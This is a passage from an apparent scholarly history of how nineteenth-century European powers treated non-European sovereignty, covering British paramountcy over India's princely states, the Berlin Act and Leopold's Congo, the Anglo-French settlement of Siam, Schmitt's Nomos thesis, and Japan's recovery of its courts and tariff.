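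This method restrained the British a little, since Maine used the 1830 disclaimer to reject what the Bombay government wanted. But it mostly worked in their favor, because each intervention that a chief was too weak to resist became evidence of a right to intervene again. Maine admitted that the British government had to interpret the evidence itself, though he saw nothing wrong with that.

The word "always" is wrong as a history of ideas. *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* (Bartelson, 2011) shows that the French jurist Jean Bodin insisted in 1576 that sovereignty could not be divided, and that Thomas Hobbes agreed in 1651. Bodin thought that if a king and nobles tried to share it, they would fight until one of them had it all. Bartelson also argues that the idea of indivisible sovereignty makes it possible to divide authority in practice, because it defines what there is to divide. Maine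 did something similar in his minute. He let the chiefs have parts of sovereignty, but gave the indivisible part a different name and assigned it to Britain.

Maine wrote that the great powers would also intervene if a group of small independent states in the middle of Europe were falling into anarchy, so he did not think he was applying a special rule to Indians. He thought that anyone who objected would do so because they suspected the powers of wanting territory, and that Britain's motives in Kathiawar were above suspicion. This complicates Keene's use of the minute as evidence of a separate colonial practice. But in Europe a rival government could voice suspicion of an intervening power's motives and act on it, while in Kathiawar only Britain's own government was in a position to question Britain's motives.

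### How paramountcy outgrew the treaties

By 1864 the British had gone from interfering in states to abolishing them. The governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed several in the late 1840s and early 1850s because their rulers had died without a natural heir. In 1856 he annexed Awadh, a large and wealthy kingdom in the north, for misgovernment. Under a treaty of 1801, its ruler had given the Company about half his land and promised to govern the rest for his subjects' benefit, with the Company's advice. British officials reported decades of extortion and disorder. When the last king, Wajid Ali Shah, refused to sign a new treaty handing over the government, the British took control without his agreement.

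The same British cabinet dealt with misgovernment in Europe that year. Britain and France protested to Ferdinand II, king of the Two Sicilies in southern Italy, about his treatment of political prisoners. When he rejected their interference, they withdrew their envoys but did not depose him or take his kingdom.

Awadh and Ferdinand's Italian kingdom are nearly similar enough to show that Europeans applied different rules inside and outside Europe. But Britain had a treaty about good government with Awadh and none with Ferdinand, who could also expect sympathy from Austria and Russia, while Awadh had no outside support. Still, the British government plainly thought that bad government could justify annexing an Indian kingdom, and it made no such claim about an Italian one.

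Many of the Company's Indian soldiers came from Awadh, which became a center of revolt when part of the Company's army mutinied in 1857. After suppressing the revolt, the British government took over from the Company and gave up annexation as a general policy. In 1860 Lord Canning, the first viceroy, set out two principles that his successors followed. The first was to preserve the states, partly by letting princes without sons adopt heirs. The second was to intervene in time to stop gross misgovernment, so individual rulers were no more secure than before, even though their states were.

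In 1873 the British appointed a commission to investigate complaints against the government of Baroda, a state in western India. Its ruler, Malhar Rao, objected that his relations with Britain did not permit such an inquiry. The viceroy, Lord Northbrook, answered that the treaties amply justified it, but that it also had other grounds. He argued that Britain was partly responsible for what Malhar Rao did because British troops protected him, and he refused to "employ British troops to protect any one in a course of wrong-doing".

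The following year somebody apparently tried to poison the Resident, Britain's representative at Baroda. A second commission split over whether Malhar Rao was guilty, with its three British members on one side and its three Indian members on the other. The British deposed him anyway in 1875, citing his misgovernment, and approved a boy from another branch of the family as his successor. Northbrook's letter makes him a real counterpart to Keene's imagined colonial official, though he was less willing than that official to admit that he was overriding a treaty.

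A case in Manipur, on the border with Burma, tested the states' legal position more directly. In 1891, after a palace dispute forced out the maharaja, a senior British official named Quinton arrived with orders to remove the maharaja's brother, who commanded the army. Fighting broke out, and the Manipuris captured and beheaded Quinton and four other British officers. The British sent an expedition and tried the Manipuri leaders for waging war against Queen Victoria. Their lawyer argued that Manipur was independent and that the commander had defended his house against a government that attacked without declaring war.

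The government of India hanged the commander and published its answer eight days later. It declared that the "principles of international law have no bearing" on its relations with states under the queen's supremacy. It compared resisting the arrest to resisting a police officer with a warrant in British India. Maine had used international law to decide what Britain could do in Kathiawar. In 1891 his successors said it did not apply, although they still treated the states as foreign territory when that suited them.

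This change affected Hyderabad in 1926, when the Nizam claimed that he could negotiate with Britain as an equal on everything except foreign affairs. The viceroy, Lord Reading, replied that British supremacy did not rest only on treaties but "exists independently of them". This meant that Britain was no longer limited, as the Company had been in 1800, to the powers the Nizam had signed away, and that he kept only the powers Britain had not decided to use.

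Reading added that Britain decided all disputes between itself and a state. It might appoint a court of arbitration, but only to give advice. A Chamber of Princes had met since 1921, but its decisions were not binding. So although Maine had used the German states as a precedent for dividing sovereignty in India, the Indian princes had no equivalent of the diet and courts through which German princes could resist their emperor.

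### Mill's case for different rules

John Stuart Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years and for much of that time drafted its letters about the princely states. His *Writings on India* include papers he wrote for the Company in 1858, the year it lost power. His 1859 essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* mostly argues that civilized nations should stay out of one another's internal affairs, but he thought it a grave error to extend this rule to peoples he called barbarians.

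Mill gave two main reasons. International rules depend on reciprocity, and he thought the peoples he called barbarians could not be relied on to follow any rules. He also thought they would probably benefit from foreign conquest, because independence held back their development. In his view, they had no rights as nations, except to treatment that would prepare them to become nations, but the ordinary moral rules between individuals still applied.

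Mill defended the annexation of Awadh by arguing that the East India Company had disarmed the Indian states for its own security and then had to lend them its troops. This protected a ruler from invasion and revolt, the two things that might have restrained him, so Britain was to blame if he plundered his subjects. Britain had tolerated such plunder in Awadh for half a century, and Mill therefore called the annexation "a criminally tardy discharge of an imperative duty".

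The claim about reciprocity fits the historical record poorly. The Nizams of Hyderabad accepted an East India Company garrison, gave up independent diplomacy, fought beside the Company against Mysore and stayed on the British side in 1857, but Britain still broke its promise not to interfere with their ministers and subjects. The Company annexed Awadh in 1856, although Awadh's rulers had lent it large sums and had not fought it since the 1760s.

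Mill's best evidence was that the rulers of Oudh had ignored their promise of 1801 to govern well. But an Indian ruler can break faith with Britain only if he can make a binding promise. Mill could say that such promises bind under ordinary morality rather than the law of nations, but then Britain's promise to the Nizam was binding too.

In Europe, states keep to rules of restraint partly because the other side can retaliate. But the Company had removed the princes' means of retaliating by forbidding them to make alliances or wage war.

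Mill's argument about Awadh is stronger, and Northbrook and Maine reasoned similarly. Maine thought Britain had helped cause the disorder in Kathiawar by stopping the small wars through which larger states would have absorbed the tiny ones. But the argument doesn't depend on anyone being a barbarian. French troops protected the pope's government in Rome from 1849, and many Europeans thought he ruled badly. On Mill's reasoning, France shared the blame for that misrule, yet hardly anyone concluded that it should annex Rome. A protector who makes misrule possible can also withdraw his troops, as France eventually did, but Mill gave that option little attention when he moved from Britain's responsibility to its right to rule.

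Many people in Awadh joined the revolt a year after the annexation, including peasants whom the new land settlement was supposed to help. This suggests they did not think the annexation had helped them, though some were following landlords who had lost estates.

In a 2010 study, the economist Lakshmi Iyer compared the long-run effects of direct and princely rule. The British tended to annex the better farmland, so a simple comparison would make direct rule look better than it was. Iyer therefore used the annexations under Dalhousie that followed a ruler's death without a natural heir, since these were unrelated to the quality of the land. She found that districts formerly under direct rule had fewer schools, health centers and good roads after independence than formerly princely districts. Her study can't show what would have happened in Awadh, which Dalhousie annexed for a different reason,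 but it counts against a general presumption that British rule was better for the ruled.

Mill's argument also required a ruling government that would prepare its subjects for independence. Henry Russell, a former Resident at Hyderabad, told a House of Commons committee in 1832 that philanthropists would count it a success if Indians became strong enough to expel the British. But he recommended that the British govern kindly and keep all substantial power, because Indians "must be either above us or below us". Briggs quotes this evidence in his preface and notes that a general had recently cited it in official papers on reorganizing the Indian army.

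### The line that officials could not fix

The legal historian Lauren Benton uses the term quasi-sovereignty for the position of states like these, which had some powers of government but no external independence. In *From International Law to Imperial Constitutions* (2008) and *A Search for Sovereignty* (2010), she describes how British officials tried to define it in law. They began with international law, found that it gave the princes arguments they could use against the British, and turned to something more like an imperial constitution. That did not give them firm rules either, so they often treated each dispute as a political matter for the government to decide.

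The official record supports her. Acts of Parliament in 1861 and 1876 described the princes as allies of the queen, while an act of 1889 placed them under her suzerainty, or overlordship. As late as 1906, the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, considered the status of Kathiawar. It agreed with Maine that Kathiawar was not, as a whole, British territory. But it held that British officials who decided appeals from Kathiawar's courts were acting politically, so the losing side could not appeal to a British court.

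Railways, telegraphs and military stations caused more trouble, because the British wanted to control those inside the states. A senior official, Robert Holland, admitted in 1919 that Britain had developed new doctrines about such matters without always asking the rulers. That year officials and princes listed 23 points on which the states complained of unwarranted interference. A decade later, they had agreed on procedures for only nine of them.

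Some of this vagueness was deliberate. In a speech in 1909, the viceroy, Lord Minto, said that British policy was to avoid general rules as far as possible because the states differed so much. The Indian States Committee later headed one of its paragraphs "Impossible to define paramountcy". Minto's reason was fair, but it is also hard to accuse a government of exceeding powers it has not defined.

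This is a problem for Keene, whose idea of an order requires known rules as well as institutions. British India had the institutions, including a Resident at each major court and a department that kept records of past decisions. Princes and officials also knew many of the working rules, such as the ban on independent diplomacy. But on the most important question, how far Britain could intervene, the only firm rule was that Britain would decide. The Indian States Committee quoted the lawyer John Westlake, who saw nothing odd in this and wrote that in India "an acknowledged supreme will decides every question", whereas in Britain a balance of power made constitutional questions harder to settle.

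The Indian evidence supports the claim that different rules applied within Europe and beyond it, but only unevenly. European governments also broke treaties with one another, though they usually had to argue that the treaty or international law allowed it. After 1891 the British could tell an Indian prince that international law did not apply to him and that their authority extended beyond his treaty.

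### Whether India was typical

Armitage doubts that divided sovereignty describes Latin America, Australia or much of Africa. The same doubt applies to most of India, because British officials governed about four-fifths of its people directly rather than through a prince.

Australia is the clearest counterexample. In 1835 a colonist named John Batman tried to acquire land around what is now Melbourne by making a treaty with Aboriginal leaders. The governor of New South Wales declared the treaty void on the ground that the land belonged to the Crown. The British refused to recognize that Aboriginal authorities had any powers to give, rather than taking some of their powers and guaranteeing the rest, as they did with the Indian princes.

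Latin America is a less clear case. The Spanish Crown let many Indigenous towns have their own councils and let some hereditary lords collect tribute. But it treated the councillors and lords as subjects who held office under the king, not as foreign rulers who had kept part of their sovereignty. They were more like the regents on Java than like the Nizam.

The Indian model spread elsewhere. In 1874 the sultan of Perak, on the Malay Peninsula, agreed to follow a British Resident's advice on everything except Malay religion and custom. After conquering the emirates of northern Nigeria in the early 1900s, the British let the emirs keep their courts and a share of the taxes. France kept local monarchs in Tunisia and Cambodia. These examples show a common method of colonial government, but most come from places with established monarchies whose officials could collect taxes and keep order cheaply.

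Keene could instead make a broader claim, that European governments thought themselves entitled to decide how much authority a non-European people should keep. This claim would cover the Nizam, the emirs and the Aboriginal leaders whom Batman met. But it would weaken his argument that divided sovereignty was a distinctive institution of the order outside Europe, because a government that leaves local rulers no authority isn't dividing sovereignty with them.

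## What agreements among rival powers did to Africa and to Siam

When the government of India announced in 1891 that international law did not apply to its dealings with the Indian princes, no other European government was in a position to object. In tropical Africa, however, the Europeans were still competing. Agents of Britain, France, Portugal, Germany and the king of the Belgians had been signing treaties with local rulers, sometimes for the same stretch of river, and their governments had to decide how far to quarrel over the resulting claims.

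The most pressing dispute was over the mouth of the Congo. In February 1884 Britain agreed to recognize Portugal's claim there in return for free trade and navigation. British merchants disliked the treaty, and France and Germany opposed it. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, then called a conference in Berlin, which ran from November 15, 1884 to February 26, 1885. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference*, fourteen states took part, including the United States and the Ottoman Empire. No government from sub-Saharan Africa took part.

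### What the Berlin Act required

The agreement they signed, printed in full in "The World and Japan" Database's *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa*, is mostly about trade. Merchants of every nation could trade on equal terms in the Congo basin and in a broad belt from there to the Indian Ocean. Governments in the region could not grant monopolies, and they could not charge import duties for at least twenty years.

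The ruler of any territory in this zone could choose to declare it neutral, and the signatories promised to respect that neutrality if the ruler behaved accordingly. Signatories that had a serious dispute over the region had to try mediation before going to war.

The Act's rules on new claims covered only the coasts. A government that took coastal land, or declared a protectorate over it, had to notify the other signatories so that they could make their own claims. If it occupied the land, it also had to maintain enough authority there to protect existing rights and freedom of trade, a requirement usually called effective occupation. A government could avoid this second duty by declaring a protectorate instead. Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes that European powers later claimed land in the interior without showing that they had occupied it effectively.

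Like the discovery rule in America, these provisions settled which European government had the better claim and left out the people who lived on the land. John Kasson, an American delegate, pointed this out and suggested that a valid claim should also require the inhabitants' voluntary consent. The chairman replied that this raised delicate questions, and the conference did not include the requirement in the Act.

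In Article 6, the signatories bound themselves to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes", to improve their moral and material condition and to help suppress slavery. They also guaranteed Africans freedom of worship. These commitments made civilization a purpose, in Keene's sense, and extended toleration to individual believers but not to their governments.

The Act contained almost nothing to make governments keep these promises. It provided for an international commission that would manage navigation on the Congo and could examine disputes about the Act if the governments concerned agreed. But the commission could not form until five signatories had named delegates, and they never did. Even if they had, anyone wronged by the commission's staff would have had to complain through his own country's consul, so the Congolese, who had no consuls, could not have complained.

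The Act does not divide Africa into colonies, although many people believe that the delegates drew the map at Berlin. Governments drew most of the map later, usually in agreements between two of them. On the east coast, the Act applied free trade to an independent state's territory only with that state's consent, which protected the sultan of Zanzibar as well as Portugal. But in 1886 Britain and Germany agreed to limit the sultan's mainland possessions to a coastal strip ten miles deep and divided much of the land behind it into spheres of influence for themselves. The conference probably made such agreements easier by giving governments a regular way to announce claims, but they still had to negotiate the boundaries.

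### Leopold's Congo

King Leopold II of Belgium gained the most from the negotiations. Belgian politicians did not want a colony, so he worked through a private association, which he presented as a group of wealthy philanthropists, and sent the explorer Henry Morton Stanley to make treaties with chiefs along the river. The United States and Germany recognized the association before the conference opened, and most of the other governments did so separately while it met. The Act never mentions the association, which became the Congo Free State in 1885 with Leopold as its absolute ruler.

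The Liberal politician Herbert Samuel later told the House of Commons that the powers had given Leopold the territory "chiefly in order that none of the other Powers should possess it". France, which claimed the north bank, had obtained first refusal if Leopold ever sold. The Free State was therefore a kind of buffer between rival empires, but one ruled by a European king.

Between 1885 and 1889 Leopold's government declared that it owned all vacant land, meaning everything except Congolese villages and plantations and a few European holdings. This was the old argument about uncultivated land, but in the Congo it also let the state claim the rubber, which came from wild vines in the forest. Under that claim, a villager who sold rubber to a passing merchant was selling state property. A trader named Rabinek received a one-year sentence for trading in a closed district and died before serving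 it.

The state worked part of the land directly and leased much of the rest to companies, usually taking half the shares. One of the rubber companies paid a dividend of 470 percent in 1900. The state set villagers quotas of rubber or food and posted armed African soldiers, called sentries, in the villages to enforce them. Samuel said the state had forced 11,000 of its 16,000 soldiers to enlist. Soldiers cut off the hands of people they had killed and showed them to their officers as proof. In 1899 the American missionary William Sheppard counted 81 hands drying over a fire in the camp of a raiding party, whose leader said a state officer had sent him.

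### Which checks worked in the Congo

The British government knew that Leopold had broken his promises well before it acted. In March 1903 Lord Cranborne, a junior foreign minister, told Parliament that Article 6 was "undoubtedly binding" on the Free State, but added that the government was not contemplating any action (Hansard, 1903).

Samuel raised the matter in a debate that May, which Hansard's *Congo Free State* records. He moved that the government confer with the other signatories, and his motion included a statement that Leopold's government had constantly violated its guarantees. The prime minister, Arthur Balfour, accepted the request but wanted the statement removed, arguing that the House had held no judicial inquiry and should not condemn a friendly government. Samuel agreed to remove it. The courtesy that European states owed each other thus gave Leopold some protection for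 what he did in Africa. But it did not prevent the debate, and Edmond Fitzmaurice argued that it shouldn't apply to the Free State, because this was an artificial creation with conditions attached and not a state like France or Austria.

A few weeks later Fitzmaurice asked about setting up the river commission, and Cranborne answered that nobody had complained about navigation (Hansard, 1903). In August the foreign secretary, Lansdowne, asked the other powers to consider whether the Free State was meeting its obligations (*Dispatch of Lord Lansdowne to the signatories of the Berlin Act*, 1903). He suggested that the international court at The Hague might rule on the trade monopolies. The powers held no conference, and the case never went to The Hague.

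Other governments had reasons not to intervene in Leopold's Congo. France had let concession companies into its own Congo colony, where they committed similar abuses. Rivalry among the powers had put Leopold in power, and it also made them reluctant to remove him, because nobody could be sure who would get the territory if he lost it. France had first refusal. Charles Dilke, who seconded Samuel's motion, suspected that this uncertainty had made the British government timid, and said he would rather see France take the Congo than let things continue.

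Some people who could reach a rival power's territory found refuge there. A governor of the French Congo reported that one company's agents had driven 30,000 people across the river to the French side.

The British consul, Roger Casement, traveled into the interior in the summer of 1903. He found that places he had known in the 1880s had lost much of their population, and took statements from refugees and people who had been mutilated. Project Gutenberg's *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* shows that he submitted his report on December 11, 1903, and that the Foreign Office sent it to Paris and other capitals the following February. Casement also encouraged E. D. Morel, a former shipping clerk who had noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo and carried back little except guns and ammunition. In 1904 Morel founded the Congo Reform Association. It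 held public meetings across Britain, and at many of them missionaries showed photographs of mutilated Congolese.

Leopold answered by appointing his own commission of inquiry, but in 1905 it confirmed most of the main charges. This made it much harder for Belgians to dismiss the campaign as a British plot. After long negotiations over money, the Belgian parliament voted to annex the Congo, and Belgium took over in November 1908. Britain withheld recognition until 1913.

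Of the three possible checks, the public campaign had the most effect. It relied on the treaty, which gave the British government a legal reason to complain about how a foreign ruler treated his subjects, and gave merchants who cared mainly about the monopolies a reason to join in. Part of the French Congo was in the same free-trade zone under the same treaty, but Britain put far less pressure on France, whose friendship it wanted. Leopold was vulnerable because he was both bound by the treaty and weak. The wild rubber was also running out, and Congolese revolts made it expensive to collect, so by 1908 he had less to lose than a few years earlier.

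The remedy replaced one European government with another, and the Congolese, who had supplied most of the evidence against Leopold, had no say in the choice. Belgium ended the rubber system in stages but kept some forms of compulsory labor.

### How Britain and France settled Siam

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya on one side and French Indochina on the other. It lost a great deal of territory but never became a colony. Jeshurun (1970), in *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam*, used British and French archives to trace how the two governments decided this without consulting the Siamese.

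In 1892 France proposed making the Mekong River the boundary between the British and French spheres of influence. Siam held land on both banks. According to a British official, Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, was willing to agree because the line at least bound the French "not to go beyond a certain point". The government of India objected that it implied France "was free to go up to that point". Both readings were correct, and most agreements of this kind likewise limited a rival's expansion while implying that it was free to expand up to the limit.

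Siam asked Britain that winter to defend it against annexation, and offered in return not to give up territory without British approval. The new foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, refused, and his officials advised the Siamese to give up the east bank "and save the rest". In July 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and France issued an ultimatum and blockaded the coast.

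Rosebery let France have the east bank of the Mekong, but he threatened war when he thought France was about to take Battambang and Siem Reap, two western Cambodian provinces under Siamese rule that would have brought the French much closer to Bangkok. He told the prime minister that Britain did not want another great military power on India's eastern frontier, and that French tariffs would destroy Britain's trade with Siam, which made up nearly all of Siam's foreign trade. Under the treaty of October 1893 (Directory and Chronicle, *Treaty and Convention between France and Siam*), Siam gave up everything east of the Mekong. It kept the two provinces but agreed not to fortify them.

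Britain then tried to get France to join it in guaranteeing what was left of Siam, but the French were in no hurry. In March 1895 Britain sent 130 Gurkha soldiers to occupy Mong Sing, a small town on the upper Mekong that France also claimed, and the cabinet proposed to withdraw them in return for the guarantee. One minister's only regret was that a guarantee of all Siam would include the Malay states in the south, "which some day, we may want to take".

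Salisbury, back in office, solved that problem by offering to guarantee less. *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, a dispatch from the American ambassador in Paris, contains the text of the declaration that Britain and France signed on January 15, 1896. Each promised not to send troops into the valley of the Chao Phraya (then usually called the Menam), which contains Bangkok, without the other's consent, not to seek special privileges there, and not to make an agreement letting a third power do either. They did not promise to defend Siam. The declaration also shared out commercial privileges in two Chinese provinces and arranged for commissioners to draw a boundary in West Africa.

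Salisbury knew how this would look, and in a letter published in The London Gazette he insisted that Britain fully recognized Siam's right to the rest of its territory and had singled out the valley only because British trade was concentrated there. But he and the French ambassador had privately agreed not to encourage their own subjects' ventures in the parts of Siam next to the other country's possessions. A cable from London, printed in the New Zealand Herald's *The Mekong Dispute*, had already reported that the rest of Siam was "divided between France and Great Britain".

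In February 1896 the Siamese legation in London advertised for Englishmen to work as commissioners in eastern Siam, near the French. The Foreign Office immediately forbade it.

### Buffer status and Siam's own efforts

Jeshurun gives most of the credit for Siam's independence to the declaration of 1896. Haggard and Kang (2025), in *Survival through Reforms*, argue that Siam's central position gave it time to prepare for the Europeans, and that its reforms then protected Western interests and removed the pretext for colonizing it. Works in Progress' *Why Thailand was never colonized* also points to diplomacy and careful management of the country's image abroad.

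From the 1850s Siam allowed British merchants to trade at low duties and under their own consuls' jurisdiction, so Britain could get most of what it wanted without governing the country. King Chulalongkorn later replaced many hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials, gradually abolished slavery and hired foreign advisers, including a Belgian lawyer as chief adviser. Some of these reforms extended Bangkok's power over Lao and Malay rulers who had run their own affairs.

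But reform did not stop France in 1893, and British ministers discussing Siam's future wrote mostly about the French, trade and the defense of India. They cared about Siamese government chiefly because they feared its collapse. In 1892 officials thought Siam stable enough to hold disputed land between the two empires. In 1894, after reports that the king was ill and the princes were quarreling, the foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, considered abandoning Siam or making it a protectorate, which would have needed a considerable military force. A buffer needs a working government, so the reforms probably mattered a good deal, because they made it easier for Britain and France to leave Siam alone than to run it.

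Siamese diplomats also used the rivalry between Britain and France, much as the Haudenosaunee had done in North America. In July 1894 a rumor reached London that Prince Svasti, one of their envoys, was negotiating for a French protectorate. Kimberley was alarmed and warned France that Britain would never accept one. The Foreign Office suspected that the Siamese had been feeding such stories to its inexperienced representative in Bangkok. Later that year the Siamese said they would ask both powers to take Siam under their guidance. They refused to be treated like Egypt, which Britain controlled, but wouldn't mind becoming another Belgium, whose neutrality the great powers had guaranteed. Jeshurun thinks these thinly disguised threats helped push Kimberley to act.

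His evidence can't fully settle how much the Siamese contributed, because British and French archives record what British and French ministers decided. He says Thai records might show more of what Svasti was doing. Still, Burma is a useful comparison. Its last king had also looked to France for support, but France had no army on his border and was not prepared to fight for him, and Britain annexed his country at the end of 1885. By 1893 Siam had a powerful empire on each side, and each was willing to take risks to keep the other out of Bangkok.

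### Schmitt's causal claim

European governments settled disputes with one another by dividing other people's land. Carl Schmitt, a German lawyer, argued in *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950) that peace in Europe depended on that land. "Nomos" is a Greek word for law, which Schmitt connected with taking and dividing land. He thought every legal order begins with taking land.

In Schmitt's account, Europeans from the sixteenth century onward treated the world outside Europe as open to appropriation. *Colonialism and Domination* (Craven 2012) explains his distinction between two kinds of line. The first divided land between Christian rulers within a single order, as when Spain and Portugal divided the Atlantic in the 1490s. The second, on his reading, came from later agreements between Catholic and Protestant powers, and beyond it European peace treaties did not apply and rivals could seize whatever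 they could hold.

Schmitt argued that this freedom overseas made the order within Europe possible, whereas Keene says only that the two orders had different rules. In Schmitt's account, states could compete for new land without having to destroy each other, so in Europe they came to treat one another as lawful enemies. They fought limited wars between regular armies and made peace with the loser. He thought these limits collapsed when open land ran out and lawyers stopped distinguishing European soil from the rest.

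Schmitt had political reasons to tell this story. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933, publicly defended Hitler's murders of opponents in 1934, and called for the removal of Jewish influence from German law. In 1939 he proposed that Germany dominate a large region and exclude outside powers from it. His book treats the limited wars of the old European order as a great achievement and the later attempt to criminalize aggressive war as a disaster, a view that suited a defender of Germany's conduct. These motives are a reason to check his history, but they don't make his argument wrong. Koskenniemi's *Expanding Histories of International Law* places the book among a few "ultra-realist" works that identified international law with imperial power well before postcolonial scholars did.

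If Schmitt were right, European wars should have been milder when there was plenty of land to take elsewhere, and colonial rivalry should have drawn conflict away from Europe. The timing does not fit the first prediction. The Thirty Years' War killed perhaps a fifth or more of Germany's people while nearly all of North America was still open to European claims. In 1866, Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks and took none of its territory, though neither state had a colonial empire where it could seek compensation. Schmitt could answer that the European rules were not yet in place in 1618, but then something besides open land must have helped produce them.

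The second prediction is no more accurate. Britain and Spain went to war over Caribbean trade in 1739, and the conflict merged with a general European war. British and French forces were fighting in the Ohio country in 1754, two years before their governments declared war. Wars that began in Europe also repeatedly spread to the colonies. The Berlin Act's neutrality provisions did not prevent this in 1914, when European armies fought across much of the zone it covered.

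The settlement of the Fashoda crisis seems to be the strongest case for Schmitt. In July 1898 a small French expedition under Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand reached Fashoda, an abandoned fort on the upper Nile in what is now South Sudan, after a two-year journey. Britain regarded the whole Nile valley as essential to its hold on Egypt. In September General Herbert Kitchener arrived with gunboats and a much larger force, having just defeated the Sudanese state at Omdurman. The two officers were polite to each other and left the matter to their governments, which came close to war. France ordered Marchand to withdraw in November. In March 1899 the two governments agreed on a boundary between the Nile basin and the lands farther west, where Britain left France free to expand.

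So the rivals avoided a war and settled their dispute with African land, but the same land had caused the dispute. France backed down because it had a weaker navy, a political crisis at home, little help from its Russian ally and a more dangerous enemy in Germany. None of these reasons depended on having somewhere else to expand. The threat of war over Battambang and Siem Reap in 1893 is similar evidence, since Britain and France had plenty of land to divide in Southeast Asia and it brought them closer to fighting.

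A weaker version of Schmitt's claim is easier to defend. When two governments already wanted to avoid war, it helped to have territory to trade that neither considered part of its own country. The 1896 declaration covered four regions in one bargain, and Jeshurun sees it as a forerunner of the 1904 agreements that settled most colonial quarrels between Britain and France. But European land could serve the same purpose, as Poland's did for Russia, Prussia and Austria. The 1904 agreements also did not make Europe as a whole more peaceful, since they helped to align Britain with France against Germany.

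### When rivals divided a country

In these cases, rivals tended to divide a third party's territory when each could take a part it wanted and could hold, and when taking it would do them less harm than continuing to quarrel. Prussia, Russia and Austria could each take the part of Poland next to them. Britain and Germany could each take part of the East African mainland, where the sultan's forces could not stop them.

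Rival powers refrained from taking a country when each feared the other having it more than it wanted the country for itself. This was also true in the Congo, but the people there still lost their independence. The powers had not recognized any local government that could keep order over the whole region and give them equal access to trade, so they recognized Leopold's. Siam had such a government. It also had outlying territory that Britain and France could take while leaving the center alone, though the Siamese had little reason to see this as an advantage.

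A third party could also make conquest too difficult, as Ethiopia did. Its army destroyed an Italian invasion force at Adwa in 1896, and Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence. Ten years later Britain, France and Italy negotiated an agreement about Ethiopia without inviting its emperor. They promised to respect the country's integrity, but they also agreed on which interests each would protect if it fell apart.

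Protection that depends on rivalry can weaken when the rivals reconcile. In the *Declaration between the United Kingdom and France concerning Siam* (FCDO, 1904), Britain and France confirmed their promises about the Chao Phraya valley, recognized British influence to the west of it and French influence to the east, and disclaimed any wish to annex Siamese territory. In 1907 Siam gave France Battambang and Siem Reap, the provinces over which Britain had threatened war fourteen years earlier. Country Studies describes this as a forced surrender, while Jeshurun calls it a proper negotiation, and Siam did get some territory and legal concessions in return. Britain did not resist, and in 1909 it took over Siam's claims to four Malay states in exchange for a railway loan and more authority for Siamese courts over British subjects.

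## How Japan, the mandates and the colonies gained sovereign standing

In 1909, Siam gave up its claims to the Malay states and in return regained some authority for its courts over British subjects. Ten years earlier, Japan had become the first Asian state to recover full authority over foreigners, largely by meeting conditions that European governments had set.

### The treaties of 1858

In July 1858 the American consul Townsend Harris persuaded the shogun's government to sign a commercial treaty, partly by warning that a British fleet would soon arrive from China and ask for more. The Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France had obtained similar treaties by October.

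Japan agreed to open more ports and let foreigners live in them. If a foreigner was accused of a crime against a Japanese person, his own consul tried him under his own country's law. The treaties also fixed Japan's import duties, and in 1866 the powers got most of them cut to 5 percent. These terms were unequal because Japan got no matching rights in return. American courts tried Japanese visitors to the United States, and Congress set its own tariffs.

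From 1872, either side could ask to revise the treaties, but the old terms stayed in force until both agreed on new ones. In 1878 the United States offered to give Japan back control of its tariff if the other powers did the same. Britain refused, and the offer lapsed.

Japan had therefore lost two powers of government and kept the rest. Unlike the Nizam of Hyderabad, who had lost control of his diplomacy and accepted a foreign garrison, Japan kept its own army and conducted its own diplomacy, which gave it some means of regaining the lost powers.

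In an 1883 book, James Lorimer set out a theory that made this arrangement seem proper. *An English School Analysis of Colonialism, Decolonization and the Emergence of the Post-Colonial States* (Basu Mellish, 2026) relies on Bull's summary of it. Lorimer classed the nations of Europe and the Americas as civilized, with a right to full recognition, and Turkey, Persia, Siam, China and Japan as barbarous, with a right to partial recognition. He considered everyone else savage and entitled only to recognition as human beings.

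In practice, full recognition meant that each government trusted the others' courts to try its citizens. A partially recognized state could sign treaties and exchange ambassadors, but its courts did not have that trust, so British merchants in Yokohama lived under British law. In Lorimer's scheme, the leaders of "savage" peoples did not count as governments at all, although Europeans kept signing treaties with such leaders in Africa.

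Basu Mellish describes both lower ranks as international outlaws with none of the protections that members enjoyed. That is too strong for Japan, whose treaty partners accepted its authority over its own subjects and expected it to keep its word. Lorimer also allowed for promotion, and thought that if Japan kept progressing for another twenty years, lawyers might have to decide whether it deserved full recognition.

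### How Japan got its courts and tariff back

A Japanese government mission toured America and Europe from 1871 to 1873 and found that no government there would give up its consular courts until Japanese law looked more like Western law. Japan abolished judicial torture in 1879. In 1882 it brought in a penal code drafted by the French lawyer Gustave Boissonade, and in 1889 it adopted a constitution.

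Many Japanese already thought the consular courts were the less civilized ones. In 1886 the British steamer *Normanton* sank off the Japanese coast. The captain and the other Europeans escaped in lifeboats, and all the Japanese passengers drowned. A British consular inquiry cleared the captain. After a public outcry, another consular court gave him three months in prison.

The foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, was then negotiating a compromise that would put foreign judges in Japanese courts for cases involving foreigners. Critics thought this would make Japan's courts even less independent, and he had to resign in 1887. His successor, Okuma Shigenobu, offered a similar compromise and lost a leg when a nationalist threw a bomb at him.

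Britain finally agreed in July 1894 to give up its courts in Japan. The change would take effect after at least five years, during which Japan would complete its new legal codes. The other powers followed, and consular jurisdiction ended in the summer of 1899. Japan gained full control of its tariff in 1911, when the treaties of the 1890s expired.

This is fairly good evidence that the standard of civilization worked as a rule, since Japan did what the powers asked and they did what they had promised in return. But strength mattered too, because Britain wanted a friend in East Asia against Russia and Japan was building a modern navy. The Japanese writer Okakura Kakuzo complained in 1906 that Westerners had called his country barbarous while it was at peace and civilized once it began killing people in Manchuria. He was exaggerating, because Britain had signed its treaty shortly before Japan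 went to war with China. In 1902 Britain promised China that it would give up its courts there too, once it was satisfied with Chinese law. It did so in 1943, when China was its wartime ally.

### What Japan did to its neighbors

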